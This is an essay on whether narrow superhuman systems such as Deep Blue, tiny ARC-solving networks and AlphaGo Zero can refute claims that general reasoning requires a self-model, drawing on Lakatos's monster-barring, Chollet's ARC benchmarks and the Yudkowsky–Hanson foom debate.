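# Whether narrow superhuman performance can refute claims about what general reasoning requires

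## The claim, the counterexample and the reply

A self-model is information in a system that represents that system as itself: what it is, what it can do, or what it will do. Theorists of artificial intelligence disagree about whether a machine needs one to reason well across a wide range of problems. In a common form of this disagreement, one person claims that highly capable general reasoning is impossible without an accurate model of the reasoner. Another points to chess engines, which have outplayed every human for about twenty years and contain nothing that represents the engine as a thing in the world. The first replies that the claim was about general reasoning, not chess.

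That answer can be a fair correction or a dodge, and the wording alone does not show which.

Chattopadhyay (2026), in *Thermodynamic Measure of Intelligence*, defends a strong form of the claim, that an intelligent system needs a model of its world "with itself in it", because the system is part of that world. A sufficiently general model therefore has to cover the system's own state, memory, uncertainty and actions, and how its information may later change. Chattopadhyay credits an earlier version to Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, who thought that a system tackling hard problems must keep track of its own goals, resources and progress as well as the situation outside it. This is a necessity claim, meaning a claim that no system can do a certain kind of reasoning without a certain feature. One real system that does the reasoning without the feature is enough to refute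 it, which is why the chess engine looks like a strong counterexample.

The scope reply is that a narrow counterexample such as a chess engine does not refute the claim, because the claim concerns only open-ended reasoning by a system that is part of the world it reasons about. In the case of AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, the reply is that a system that has to generalise may need a self even if one that plays only one game does not.

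### Narrow systems, general reasoning and grades of self-model

A narrow system performs well on one task, or on a small set of related tasks that its builders fixed in advance, so a program that plays chess, Go and shogi is still narrow. General reasoning is the ability to handle many different goals and unfamiliar problems, including ones the builders never listed. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) makes much the same distinction between knowledge that is useful across diverse environments and a model of one narrowly specified system for a single application. Bakshi (2026), in *What General Intelligence Requires*, uses a more demanding definition, in which general intelligence is the capacity to acquire and use competences in any domain, given enough time and information. Many real disputes are about systems that fall somewhere between a chess engine and a system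 that can learn anything.

The scope reply also relies on the idea of a world-embedded reasoner, one that is part of the world it reasons about, so its predictions have to account for its own computation and actions. For example, if a program forecasts demand on the power grid that supplies its own data centre, that demand depends partly on how much computing the program does to make the forecast. A chess position, by contrast, doesn't include the computer analysing it, and further analysis doesn't change the position.

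"Self-model" is the loosest of these terms, and people who argue about it often have quite different amounts of self-knowledge in mind. Suppose that a program runs on a warehouse robot, unit 7, and plans the day's deliveries. It could have any of the following:

- Facts about itself in the third person. The program's records list unit 7 with a load limit of 40 kilos and a failing battery. They list units 1 to 6 in the same way, and nothing marks unit 7 as special.
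- Self-identification, the information "that is me". Now a camera image of unit 7 blocking an aisle is a reason for this robot to move.
- Knowledge of its own computation and limits. The program can predict that its route planner will need ten minutes for more than thirty stops, or that its weight estimates go wrong in bad light, and it plans around both.

A system with only third-person facts has no self-model in the strict sense, however many true facts it stores about unit 7. A system can also have a little knowledge of its own computation without identifying that computation as its own. Chess engines, for example, ration their thinking time against the clock by rules that their programmers wrote, which takes some information about their own computation but no self-identification. The search involves even less of a self, because the engine works through White's and Black's moves by the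 same procedure and can play either side, or both.

So a chess engine is a good counterexample to the claim that superhuman play needs self-identification, but a poor one to the much weaker claim that such play needs keeping some track of one's own computing time.

### Three readings of the claim

"General reasoning needs a self-model" has at least three readings, and people do not always notice which one they are defending.

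1. The universal reading: any very high performance, at anything hard, needs a self-model.
2. The task reading: this particular task needs a self-model.
3. The open-world reading: open-ended, world-embedded reasoning needs a self-model.

The chess engine refutes the universal reading. It refutes the task reading only for chess, so the same claim about running a company is unaffected. Douglas Hofstadter's prediction that world-beating chess would take general intelligence had the task form, though with a different necessary feature. The open-world reading survives because it is about systems that do open-ended, world-embedded reasoning, and a chess engine is not one of them.

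Even ten thousand superhuman programs for ten thousand board games would not weaken the open-world reading, unless somebody could show that they amount to a general reasoner when suitably joined together. Some people hold the bundle view, that general capability is only a collection of narrow competences. They have a reason to take narrow successes more seriously than the logic of a single counterexample allows.

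Authors also shift between the readings. Chattopadhyay starts from the observation that any system people perceive as intelligent has a model of the world that includes itself, which is the universal reading or close to it. But the supporting argument, that the system is part of its world, applies only to systems whose model of the world is "sufficiently general". Chattopadhyay then gives a theorem that might seem to close this gap.

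The theorem is about lift. Some futures are valid (they obey the rules of the domain) but would be rare if the system did nothing, and lift is the proportional increase in their probability that the system brings about. Let Φ be the share of those futures, weighted by their passive probability, that the system's internal simulation correctly picks out as targets. Let α be the largest factor by which the system can multiply the probability of a future it has picked out, and assume that the futures it missed become no likelier than before. Inside the simulation, the total probability of the rare, valid futures can then grow by a factor of at most αΦ + (1 − Φ). Subtracting 1 gives the bound:

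lift ≤ (α − 1)Φ

If α = 11 and Φ = 0.2, for example, the lift is at most 2, so the target futures become at most three times as likely. The algebra is correct, but Φ measures how well the simulation finds good outcomes, and the bound has no term for how well the system represents itself. A chess engine that reliably finds winning lines would do very well on this measure. The simulation must include the actions open to the system, but a chess engine's search includes those too. Chattopadhyay proves that a kind of foresight is necessary. The claim about the self rests on a separate, informal argument about being part of the world, and that argument supports only the open-world reading.

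The necessity result in *General agents contain world models* (2025) covers agents that stay within a set distance of the best possible performance on a sufficiently diverse set of simple goals. Such agents must have a predictive model of their environment. Because the conditions are explicit, anyone can check whether a proposed counterexample meets them. Bakshi also states a test, under which a property counts as a requirement only if its absence would keep a system from general intelligence across some non-trivial class of domains. A system that lacks the property but excels in one domain does not refute a claim of that form.

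### How a surviving claim loses support

Even if a narrow success doesn't refute the open-world reading of the claim, it can make that reading less probable. Whether it does depends on why people believed the claim.

Suppose someone argues that open-ended reasoning needs a self-model because it involves looking many steps ahead, and a reasoner that does this gets lost unless it keeps track of its own thinking. This argument applies to chess at least as well as to anything else. Its author should have expected engines without self-models to remain well below the human champions, and they did not. The conclusion may still be true, but this now looks like a bad argument for it. Suppose instead that the argument was about a reasoner that must predict events that depend on its own behaviour. That argument gives no reason to expect a program without a self-model to struggle at chess, so the success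 of chess engines does not count against it.

Some invented numbers show the size of the effect. Say that a person gives the open-world claim a probability of 0.6. If the claim is true, this person would have given a narrow system with no self-model a 0.5 chance of reaching superhuman play. If the claim is false, the chance would have been 0.9. The system then succeeds, and Bayes' theorem gives

P(claim | success) = (0.6 × 0.5) / (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.9) = 0.30 / 0.66 ≈ 0.45

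The claim has gone from more likely than not to less likely than not, though it has not been refuted. If the two chances are equal, whether both are 0.5 or both are 0.9, the claim's probability stays at 0.6 and the success is irrelevant. Only the ratio between the two chances matters, so a defender who calls chess irrelevant is asserting that this ratio is 1 and needs to give a reason for it.

With the same numbers, a failure by the narrow system would have raised the probability of the claim to 0.30 / 0.34, or about 0.88. Anyone who would have cited bad chess programs as evidence that machines need self-models must therefore accept good ones as some evidence against it. But critics should not give every new game the same weight. If a Go program succeeds for much the same reasons as a chess program did, its success adds little to the evidence from chess.

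Bakshi argues that success on narrow benchmarks is no evidence that a system meets the structural requirements for general intelligence. That may well be right, but narrow success can still bear on whether a given feature is a requirement at all, provided that the argument for requiring it implied that narrow systems would fail.

In *Proofs and Refutations (I)*, the philosopher of mathematics Imre Lakatos (1963) used the term "local counterexample" for evidence that undermines an argument without refuting its conclusion. His example comes from an imaginary classroom discussion of Euler's formula for solids with flat faces, V − E + F = 2, where V, E and F are the numbers of corners, edges and faces. A pupil finds that one step of the teacher's proof fails for a cube, but the formula itself is still true of the cube (8 − 12 + 6 = 2). Similarly, the chess engine undermines the argument from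 looking ahead without refuting its conclusion.

### When narrowing a claim is fair

The pupils in Lakatos's classroom also discuss examples that contradict the formula itself. One describes a cube with a smaller cube hollowed out inside it, for which V − E + F is 4. Another pupil, Delta, calls it a monster, not a polyhedron, because a polyhedron is a surface and this is two surfaces. The opponents then produce two tetrahedra joined along an edge, for which the sum is 3, and Delta adds a clause to the definition to exclude them. Delta adds another to exclude a picture frame, for which the sum is 0. Lakatos calls this monster-barring. An exasperated classmate proposes defining a polyhedron as any system of polygons that satisfies the formula, which would settle the matter and leave nothing to investigate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016) describes the same danger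 in restrictions generally, since each one removes content from the conjecture and repeated restrictions can eventually leave an empty tautology.

The claim that general reasoning requires a self-model is easy to protect by redefining "general reasoning". When a system without a self-model does something impressive, a defender of the claim can reply that it wasn't really general reasoning. If defenders keep replying this way, the term comes to mean "reasoning that needs a self-model".

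Narrowing a claim is not wrong in itself, though, and mathematicians often do it. In Lakatos's *Proofs and Refutations (II)*, a pupil restricts the formula to convex solids, where it seems safe. The teacher prefers this to redefining words but objects that there may still be exceptions among convex solids, that the restriction excludes many solids that obey the formula, and that the pupil chose it without consulting the proof. The teacher instead takes the restriction from the proof, whose first step is to remove one face and stretch the rest of the surface flat. This is impossible for the hollow cube and the picture frame, so the teacher claims the formula only for solids that can be stretched flat. This restriction explains what was wrong with those exceptions, and it leaves the claim open to refutation. A pupil then refutes it with a small cube on top of a larger one, which can be stretched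 flat but gives 16 − 24 + 11 = 3.

Two conditions from Lakatos also apply when someone responds to the chess engine counterexample by narrowing the claim. The claim's new range must follow from the reason given for the claim, and some possible system must still be able to refute the narrowed claim. The conditions fit imperfectly because Lakatos worked with proofs and a claim about minds usually has only an informal argument to support it, but they are strict enough to separate good replies from bad ones.

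The scope reply can meet both. If a self-model is required because a reasoner inside the world must predict the effects of its own computation and actions, then the restriction to world-embedded reasoning follows from that reason, and it excludes chess. A system would refute the restricted claim if it pursued many unfamiliar goals in the open world very well and investigators looked for self-identification in it and found none. But if the original reason was that hard problems in general demand self-knowledge, excluding chess is monster-barring. Bakshi's definition of general intelligence excludes narrow specialists from the start, which looks suspicious, but it comes with five predictions, each tied to a named family of benchmarks and to a result that would count against it.

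Lakatos asked for more than this in his later philosophy of science. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he held that each new version of a theory should predict something unexpected, and that some of those predictions should come true. By that standard, a defender who narrows the claim should also predict, before anyone builds self-ignorant systems, where they will fail.

Broadening the meaning of "self-model" is another way to save the claim, and it is harder to spot than narrowing "general reasoning". One of the pupils in *Proofs and Refutations (II)* faces a star-shaped solid with 12 faces, 30 edges and 12 corners, for which the formula gives −6. The pupil insists that the solid, seen properly, has 60 triangular faces, 90 edges and 32 corners, which gives 2 and turns the counterexample into a supporting example. A defender of the claim about general reasoning could similarly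 say that any system that acts successfully must have an implicit self-model. The idea of an implicit model is reasonable, and *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* notes that one can view even a policy, a bare rule for choosing actions, as implicitly containing a model of the world. But if success alone proves that a system has a self-model, no successful system could ever lack one, and even the chess engine must have one. A defender who appeals to implicit self-models therefore needs a test that could fail to find them.

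Four questions therefore apply to every case in which someone offers a working system against a necessity claim:

1. What exactly do the defenders say is necessary, and if it is a self-model, of which grade?
2. For which tasks do they say it is necessary, and does that range follow from their reason?
3. Does the system offered against the claim fall within that range, and does it really lack the feature?
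4. What is left of the claim afterwards, and how much support has it lost?

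## Chess and the ARC puzzles: two tasks said to need general intelligence

In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter ended a chapter on artificial intelligence with ten questions and his guesses at the answers. One question was whether a chess program would ever beat every human player. Hofstadter guessed that no program that only played chess would do so. He expected that a program that good would have general intelligence and the moods that go with it, and might turn down a game with "No, I'm bored with chess. Let's talk about poetry."

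In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, the AI researcher François Chollet (2019) recalls that in the 1970s many people thought chess required the whole range of rational thought. Allen Newell, an AI pioneer, wrote in 1973 that the game involves planning, redefining the situation and several kinds of learning. At the time, the best chess programs played at the level of good amateurs.

One of Hofstadter's two arguments was that real intelligence depends on the ability to "jump out of the system", that is, to stop following the rules of an activity and consider the activity itself. A program with this ability would not limit itself to chess just because its builders wanted it to.

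The other argument came from Eliot Hearst, a psychology professor and chess champion whom Hofstadter had befriended. Melanie Mitchell, who wrote her doctoral thesis with Hofstadter, recounts it in *Artificial Intelligence: A Guide for Thinking Humans* (2019). Experiments had shown that strong human players do not search through long lists of possible moves. They quickly recognise a position as one of a kind that calls for a certain type of strategy. Hearst concluded that programs without this general ability to perceive abstract patterns would never reach the level of the best humans.

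Put together, the reasoning goes like this:

1. A program that can beat anyone at chess must have real intelligence. (Hearst's argument supports this step.)
2. Anything with real intelligence can step outside whatever it is doing.
3. So a program that can beat anyone at chess can step outside chess, and it will not be only a chess player.

Step 2 is close to a claim about self-models, because a program that gets bored with chess must represent playing chess as something it is doing.

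### Deep Blue

IBM's chess machine Deep Blue chose its moves by looking ahead. It generated its own legal moves, the opponent's replies, its answers to those replies, and so on. It scored the position at the end of each sequence with a formula, then worked backwards from the scores, selecting at each step the best move for the side whose turn it was.

Suppose the machine has only two moves. After move A, the opponent has one reply that leaves the machine at a score of +3 and another that leaves it at −5. After move B, the replies leave it at +1 or 0. The opponent would choose the lower score each time, −5 after A and 0 after B, so the machine plays B. Deep Blue repeated this comparison over enormous numbers of positions, on hardware IBM had built for chess. Any chess knowledge in its scoring formula came from people.

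In February 1996 Deep Blue won a game against the world champion, Garry Kasparov, but lost the match. In 1997 it won a six-game rematch. Between the two matches, the computer scientist Ernest Davis pointed out in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach* that the machine had little knowledge of chess. It could only produce "a next move of extraordinary quality", and couldn't answer whether a bishop on a black square will ever stand on a white one, or define checkmate.

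Hofstadter changed his mind about chess before Kasparov lost the rematch. "My God, I used to think chess required thought," he told a reporter in February 1996. "Now, I realize it doesn't." He compared playing chess without thought to flying without flapping one's wings. In 2007 he admitted he would not have predicted the champion's defeat by "a rather boring kind of chess program architecture", and in 2014 he told Google engineers he had been "dead wrong".

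### What the match refuted and what it left alone

Deep Blue beat the best chess player in the world and could do nothing else, so the conclusion in step 3 is false, and at least one of the other two steps must be false too. Hofstadter rejected step 1. He could instead have rejected step 2 by saying that Deep Blue was intelligent, but hardly anybody who knew how the machine worked was tempted to say that.

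Hearst was right about how people play chess, but wrong to infer that any equally strong player must play the same way. Anyone who now argues that a machine must see abstract patterns because human experts do needs to explain why brute search can't do the job instead. Brute search could work in chess because the rules are exact, a machine can try out a move with very little computation, and everyone agrees on what counts as winning, but it may well not work for running a hospital. Hearst was also right that recognising patterns is useful, as AlphaGo Zero's learned judgement of Go positions later showed, but a program can have that skill for one game and nothing else.

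Step 2 still stands, because it is only about systems with real intelligence. Hofstadter still held a version of it after Deep Blue. He wrote that Deep Blue had shown chess to be more mechanical than people had realised, and that he still did not expect full human intelligence to come from anything with a much simpler architecture than a human brain.

Davis drew a stronger conclusion from the 1996 match. He argued that Kasparov won because he could step back from the game, work out where Deep Blue was weak and exploit it, and that this showed Hofstadter was "profoundly right" about the value of moving up a level. Davis added that the essential point would stand even if the next program beat a human opponent who could do this. That protects his conclusion from Deep Blue's win in 1997, but if that win doesn't count against the value of stepping back, Kasparov's win in 1996 can't have been much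 evidence for it.

### Why skill at a fixed task says so little

Chollet explains why chess turned out to be a poor test of general intelligence in machines, and his explanation applies to many other tasks. People have to learn chess, and a person who plays very well must have learned it with abilities that could also be used to learn many other things. Chess skill is therefore good evidence of general intelligence in a person, but the inference fails when a machine acquires the same skill in a different way. In Chollet's terms, skill is a product of intelligence, and Deep Blue's skill was a product of its engineers' intelligence.

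There are two ways to make a machine more skilled at a task without making it more general. One is to build in knowledge of the task, as IBM did, and the other is to supply unlimited training data. Chollet illustrates the second with a very large lookup table that stores situations from a video game with a good action for each. When a new situation comes up, it finds the most similar stored one and copies its action. With enough entries, the table would play the game superbly but be useless for anything else. OpenAI Five, a program that beat top players at the video game Dota 2, had practised for the equivalent of 45,000 years. It could handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters, and when OpenAI let the public play against it, within days ordinary players found ways to beat it reliably.

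Chollet therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system turns prior knowledge and experience into skill at unfamiliar tasks. By this definition, no single fixed task can demonstrate intelligence unless the task is to learn a wide range of new tasks. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's proposal, doubts that the everyday notion of intelligence reduces to this one quantity, but grants that learning new skills efficiently is one manifestation of it. Even without the definition, the point stands that enough prior knowledge or training data can produce skill at a task.

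### The ARC puzzles

Chollet then tried to design a test that nobody could pass with skill that came only from large amounts of training data or built-in knowledge. He created the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC, a set of 1,000 puzzles with coloured grids. Each puzzle gives about three examples of input grids paired with their output grids. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new input.

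In one of the puzzles, the input shows the start of a diagonal line and a red obstacle. In the output, the line continues until it hits the obstacle, then bounces off in a new direction. The examples contain no words. A solver has to see the coloured squares as a line and an obstacle, guess that the line is "travelling", and draw the finished grid for a new input with every square correct. Chollet allowed three attempts. He reports that people with no practice can solve most of the puzzles, usually on the first try.

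He took several precautions against bought skill:

- Every puzzle has its own rule, and 200 of the puzzles are secret, so developers can't write the solutions into a program.
- A few examples per puzzle are too few for a system that learns only from large amounts of data.
- People made most of the puzzles by hand. If a program had generated them, a developer could have reverse-engineered the program.
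- The puzzles need only the sort of knowledge that humans seem to have from birth or soon after, such as that objects hold together, how to count up to about ten, and simple geometry.

Chollet also said that a program that solved ARC as well as humans do would show that people can program a machine to do a wide range of tasks that normally need human-like reasoning, by giving it a handful of demonstrations. He called this claim "highly speculative", compared it with Newell's disappointed hopes for chess, and warned that it might fail if ARC turned out to have unintelligent shortcuts.

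### A seven-million-parameter network

*Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, October 2025) presented a neural network that solves a good share of the ARC puzzles and can't do much else. The Tiny Recursive Model has two layers and 7 million parameters, the numbers a network learns in training. Large language models have hundreds of billions or more. The network keeps a draft answer and a scratchpad. It updates the scratchpad six times, using the puzzle, the draft and the scratchpad's current contents, and then updates the draft. It runs this cycle three times per round, for up to sixteen rounds.

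For the ARC puzzles, Jolicoeur-Martineau trained the network from scratch, with no text or pictures from the internet. The training data was small, but she added 1,000 altered copies of each puzzle, which were recoloured, rotated, flipped or shifted. Training took about three days on four high-end graphics processors. At test time the network also answers 1,000 altered versions of a puzzle, and the most common answers become its final ones.

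The network scored 44.6 percent on the original ARC set, now called ARC-AGI-1, and 7.8 percent on the harder ARC-AGI-2, with two attempts per puzzle on the public evaluation sets. In the same comparison, the language model DeepSeek R1, which has almost 100,000 times as many parameters, scored 15.8 and 1.3 percent, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 37.0 and 4.9 percent. Grok 4 scored higher than the network, with 66.7 and 16.0 percent. The paper won first place in the contest's 2025 paper awards, according to the contest report, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026).

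*Test-time Adaptation of Tiny Recursive Models* (2025) notes that the figure of 7 million parameters leaves out the "task embeddings", which are strings of learned numbers that label each puzzle, with a separate label for every altered copy. With 960 puzzles, 1,000 copies of each and 512 numbers per label, the labels would hold nearly half a billion numbers, about seventy times as many as the network itself.

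The network depends heavily on these labels. Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues (2025), in *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1*, tested a version of the network that the contest organisers had released. It scored 40 percent with the correct labels, but zero when they replaced the labels with a blank or random one and left the grids unchanged. They suggest, but do not claim to have confirmed, that a label works as a key that retrieves a small program for one puzzle. This closely resembles Chollet's lookup table, although the network is not just recalling answers, because the test answers were not in its training data. Roye-Azar and colleagues also found that the 1,000-fold vote accounts for almost 11 of the 40 points. Because a label has no meaning until training gives it one, the network cannot solve a new puzzle until it has been trained on that puzzle's examples.

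This case only partly resembles Deep Blue. Chollet's claim was about a solver at human level, and the network's score of 44.6 percent is well short of that, so the claim does not cover it. The network does refute a weaker assumption that many people had come to hold, that any respectable score on ARC must reflect general reasoning ability. The steep drop on ARC-AGI-2 also suggests that this assumption is wrong.

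### The large general models

Language models have since scored much higher than the tiny network. The scores below are not strictly comparable, because the tiny network was tested on public puzzles and the contest entry on private ones, but the differences are so large that this doesn't matter much.

| System | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny Recursive Model | 44.6% | 7.8% | – | Jolicoeur-Martineau |
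| Best 2025 contest entry | – | 24% | – | ARC Prize |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | above 90% | above 90% | 7.8% | Alberto |
| Claude Opus 5 | 97.5% | 90.4% | 30.2% | The Decoder |
| GPT-6 Astra, Standard harness | – | – | 62.7% | ARC Prize |
| GPT-6 Astra, Provider Adapter harness | – | – | 99.9% | ARC Prize |

In March 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded to run the contests, released ARC-AGI-3, a set of small turn-based games without instructions. Players have to work out the controls and the goal by trial. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, people solved all 135 games, while every leading model scored below 1 percent. The scores depend on the ratio of the actions a human needed to the actions the system took, and this ratio is squared. A system that solves a level in 100 actions when the human took 10 gets 1 percent for that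 level, so a score of 7.8 percent does not mean that a model solved 7.8 percent of the games.

The GPT-5.6 Sol row is the hardest to reconcile with the view that the older puzzles measured generality. Alberto, in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, found it hard to reconcile the model's 7.8 percent on games that ordinary people can manage with its success at research mathematics and its scores above 90 percent on both earlier ARC sets. But part of the gap came from the testing software, or harness, which discarded the model's reasoning after every action. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model reached 38.3 percent in OpenAI's own tests, which kept the reasoning and summarised older material instead of cutting it off.

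The same issue explains GPT-6 Astra's two very different scores in September 2026. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes two harnesses. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model writes, while the Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. At the highest reasoning setting, Astra scored 62.7 percent with the Standard harness and 98.6 percent with the Provider Adapter. Its best result, 99.9 percent, came from the Provider Adapter at a lower reasoning setting. News reports compared that result with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent, but TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the two scores come from different harnesses and that the fair comparison is 62.7 with 7.8. Even that comparison shows a large improvement in a short time.

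ARC Prize wrote that Astra represents "meaningful progress towards generalization" but added that "we are not claiming that it is AGI" (artificial general intelligence). Its reason was that the games are small and predictable and have fixed goals, unlike the real world.

These results barely bear on self-models. Astra's notes on one game recorded where the player was, which way the player was facing and whether the player was carrying anything. A game program needs facts like these about the piece it controls, much as a chess engine needs to track the position of its own king. The notes don't show whether Astra represents itself as the thing doing the playing.

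### Solving the stand-in

General intelligence is hard to test, so people chose chess and the ARC puzzles to stand in for it. Humans use general abilities to do these tasks, so it seemed that anything that could do them must have those abilities too. Deep Blue refuted this for chess by playing well without them.

The evidence from ARC is more mixed. The tiny network solved nearly half of the original puzzles with no general ability that anyone has found. The large models solved almost all of them, but they can also do many other things, and people disagree about how general they are. Unlike Deep Blue, Astra does not obviously lack general intelligence.

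One ARC result is as clear-cut as Deep Blue's, though on a very small scale. The Decoder reports that in tests with Duke University, the model Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1 percent on one ARC-AGI-3 game with software that people had tailored to that game. It scored zero on an unfamiliar game. The near-perfect score showed real skill, but of the kind Chollet had described, which comes from people's preparation for a specific task.

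Neither case is evidence against the claim that general intelligence itself needs a self-model. But its defenders can no longer support that claim just by picking an impressive task and assuming it can't be done without a self.

### Does the bar always move?

A sceptic will notice that when a machine succeeds at a task said to need general intelligence, people turn to another task. People said this of world-class chess until a machine managed it. ARC-AGI-1, ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3 followed, and when ARC Prize announced Astra's 99.9 percent, it wrote in the same post that it was working on ideas for the next test. Pamela McCorduck, who wrote a history of artificial intelligence, observed long ago that whenever somebody got a computer to do something new, a chorus of critics replied "that's not thinking".

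This charge against Hofstadter is about half right. In 1979 he ranked chess with music and literature as a creative pursuit. In 1996 he said that it lacked their emotional depth, and that music and writing, unlike chess, need a soul. He had demoted chess after a machine began to win at it. But his doubts about machine music were older. One of his ten guesses in 1979 was that programs would not write beautiful music for a long time. When the composing program EMI appeared, he didn't explain it away, and said that it terrified him. At a lecture to music faculty and students, he had a pianist play a little-known Chopin mazurka and one by EMI, and many of the faculty picked EMI's as the real Chopin.

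Chollet's case is easier to check because he wrote so much down in advance. In 2019 he said that no score on a fixed task demonstrates intelligence, that he would keep adding puzzles, and that he would run public contests partly so that people would find the shortcuts. He also criticised ARC's format as too closed, and wrote that a better test would let the solver interact with the puzzle and would measure how much feedback it needed before it got the answers right. ARC-AGI-3 is quite close to that. None of this looks like Lakatos's monster-barring, where the new restriction is added only after the counterexample.

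The sceptic does have a point about Chollet's suggestion that a human-level ARC solver would be useful across something like the whole range of human thought. Models now score above 90 percent on those puzzles, and his own foundation says that a model that scores even higher is not AGI. The foundation may be too strict, but it seems more likely that Chollet's claim was too strong. He deserves credit for warning that it might turn out this way, although the warning doesn't make the claim true.

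Another of ARC Prize's predictions was wrong. Before it launched ARC-AGI-3, it expected machines to keep needing more actions than people to learn a new game, even once they could solve it. But with the Provider Adapter harness, Astra needed fewer actions than the median human on 96 percent of levels. ARC Prize called this a milestone. People who had cited the scores below 1 percent as evidence that language models can't reason about anything new should treat the 62.7 percent as evidence against that claim.

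The count of actions measures only what a system experiences during the game. Chollet's definition also counts what it learned beforehand, and a large model may have trained on many similar games. *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*, in The Decoder, reports results from Guanghan Ning's private set of puzzle games that hint that this earlier training matters. On a game with common mechanics, Claude Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before making a move. On a game that combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than the model before it. This is one person's benchmark, and Ning can't tell what data Anthropic used, but the results fit what we would expect if some of the skill came from training on similar games.

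Chollet wants to compare systems by how much they learn from a given amount of experience, but he concedes that fully measuring a system's prior knowledge is impractical. For a model trained on much of what people have written, it seems hopeless. A standard that nobody can apply is as unsatisfying as one that keeps changing. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises a further worry, that the whole ARC series measures an aptitude for one class of abstract puzzle.

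The 2019 paper contains a proposal that would help with both problems. Developers train a system on a game. An independent referee then makes up variants that change how the game is played, keeps them secret from the developers, and counts how much practice the system needs to get good at each one. The process is repeated for many quite different games. Matching people on such a test would not prove that a general model can do everything, but a critic who dismissed that result really would be changing the standard after the model had met it.

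## AlphaGo Zero: does mastery of one game show that general intelligence is simple?

Deep Blue's skill at chess came from the people who built it, so it was easy to deny that the machine was intelligent. AlphaGo Zero, a Go program, was harder to dismiss. DeepMind (2017), Google's AI laboratory, announced that the program had passed human strength by playing against itself, without studying any human games. If such a simple method could outdo centuries of human study, perhaps general intelligence was simpler than people had thought.

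AlphaGo Zero led to two disputes. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson disagreed about whether the program was evidence against the view that strong AI needs a great many separately built parts. The psychologist Gary Marcus argued that DeepMind had built much more into the program than its claims suggested. Both disputes depend on what a narrow system can show about general ones, though neither is about self-models.

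### How the program learns

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) describes a program with two main parts, a neural network and a tree search. The network takes in the current and recent board positions and produces a probability for each possible move and a forecast of who will win.

The search uses the network to look ahead. Each simulation starts from the current position and follows moves that have turned out well, or that the network rates highly and the search has rarely tried. When the simulation reaches a new position, the network evaluates it, and the search includes that value in the average for each move that led there. After 1,600 simulations, which take about 0.4 seconds, the program favours the moves it explored most often.

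Training works because the search usually finds better moves than the network's first guess. The program starts with random weights and plays against itself. It then adjusts the network to bring its move probabilities **p** closer to the search's probabilities **π**, and its forecast v closer to the result z (+1 for a win, −1 for a loss). It does so by minimising

l = (z − v)² − **π** · log **p** + c‖θ‖²

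The first term grows when the forecast is wrong, and the second grows when the network's move probabilities differ from the search's. The third keeps the network's weights, θ, small, which makes the network less likely to memorise particular games. A better network makes the search stronger, which in turn gives the network better targets. As in a chess engine, the same procedure plays both sides, so self-play does not need a self-model.

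After three days and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero beat the version that had defeated Lee Sedol 100 games to 0. A larger version, trained for 40 days, beat AlphaGo Master 89 to 11. Master had learned partly from human games and had beaten top professionals 60 to 0 online. Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design on human games. It predicted human moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within a day of training.

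It was unclear at first whether the method would work outside Go. In the comments under Yudkowsky's post about the program, a reader called gjm doubted that it would suit chess, where the board is small and a fast search with a crude count of the pieces already works well. Less than two months later, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) presented AlphaZero, which used nearly the same algorithm without the parts that relied on Go's symmetries. In 100 games of chess against Stockfish, a leading engine, AlphaZero won 28, drew 72 and lost none. It also won 90 of 100 games of shogi against the program Elmo. The method clearly worked for chess, although the comparison was not quite fair because AlphaZero ran on much more powerful hardware, and gjm argued that Stockfish might have done as well with the same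 computing power.

AlphaZero used the same learning algorithm for three games, but it needed a separately trained network for each one, which could play only that game.

### One tool or a thousand parts?

Since 2008, Yudkowsky and Hanson had been arguing about "foom", the possibility of one AI's abilities getting far ahead of everyone else's within weeks or even hours. Hanson thought this unlikely, partly because he expected powerful AI to depend on a large stock of knowledge and specialised components, which many companies would build and trade. If so, no single project could gain a large lead by finding a better basic design, or "architecture".

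Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, presented the Go program as evidence against this picture. His argument had three parts:

- AlphaGo Zero threw away everything people had learned about Go and became stronger. On Hanson's view, such accumulated knowledge should have been a barrier to rapid progress.
- One laboratory built it from a few well-known ideas, without a market of companies supplying Go components.
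- Go programs went from never seriously challenging a professional to being far better than any human in about two years, and this did not even require an AI that improved its own design.

Yudkowsky conceded that AlphaGo was not a general AI and that Go is a closed system in which a program can practise against itself. But he thought progress in Go should not have happened the way it did if AI progress had to be slow, specific to each domain and dependent on a large market. He challenged his opponents to write down what they now thought would slow AI down elsewhere, such as facts about the world that even a very fast learner could not pick up quickly, so that later evidence could count against those predictions.

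Hanson replied that computer science already had many simple, general tools that beat humans at particular tasks. Computers sort lists and fit straight lines to data far better than people can, but nobody takes this as a sign that general intelligence is near. He saw AlphaGo Zero as another good tool of this kind. Most useful software combines many tools in complicated ways, and programmers spend most of their effort managing the complexity. He granted that a few more tools might make this complexity unnecessary, but he didn't think finding one was much evidence that they would. He said the best evidence about how complex a strong, broad system must be is the complexity of existing systems of that kind.

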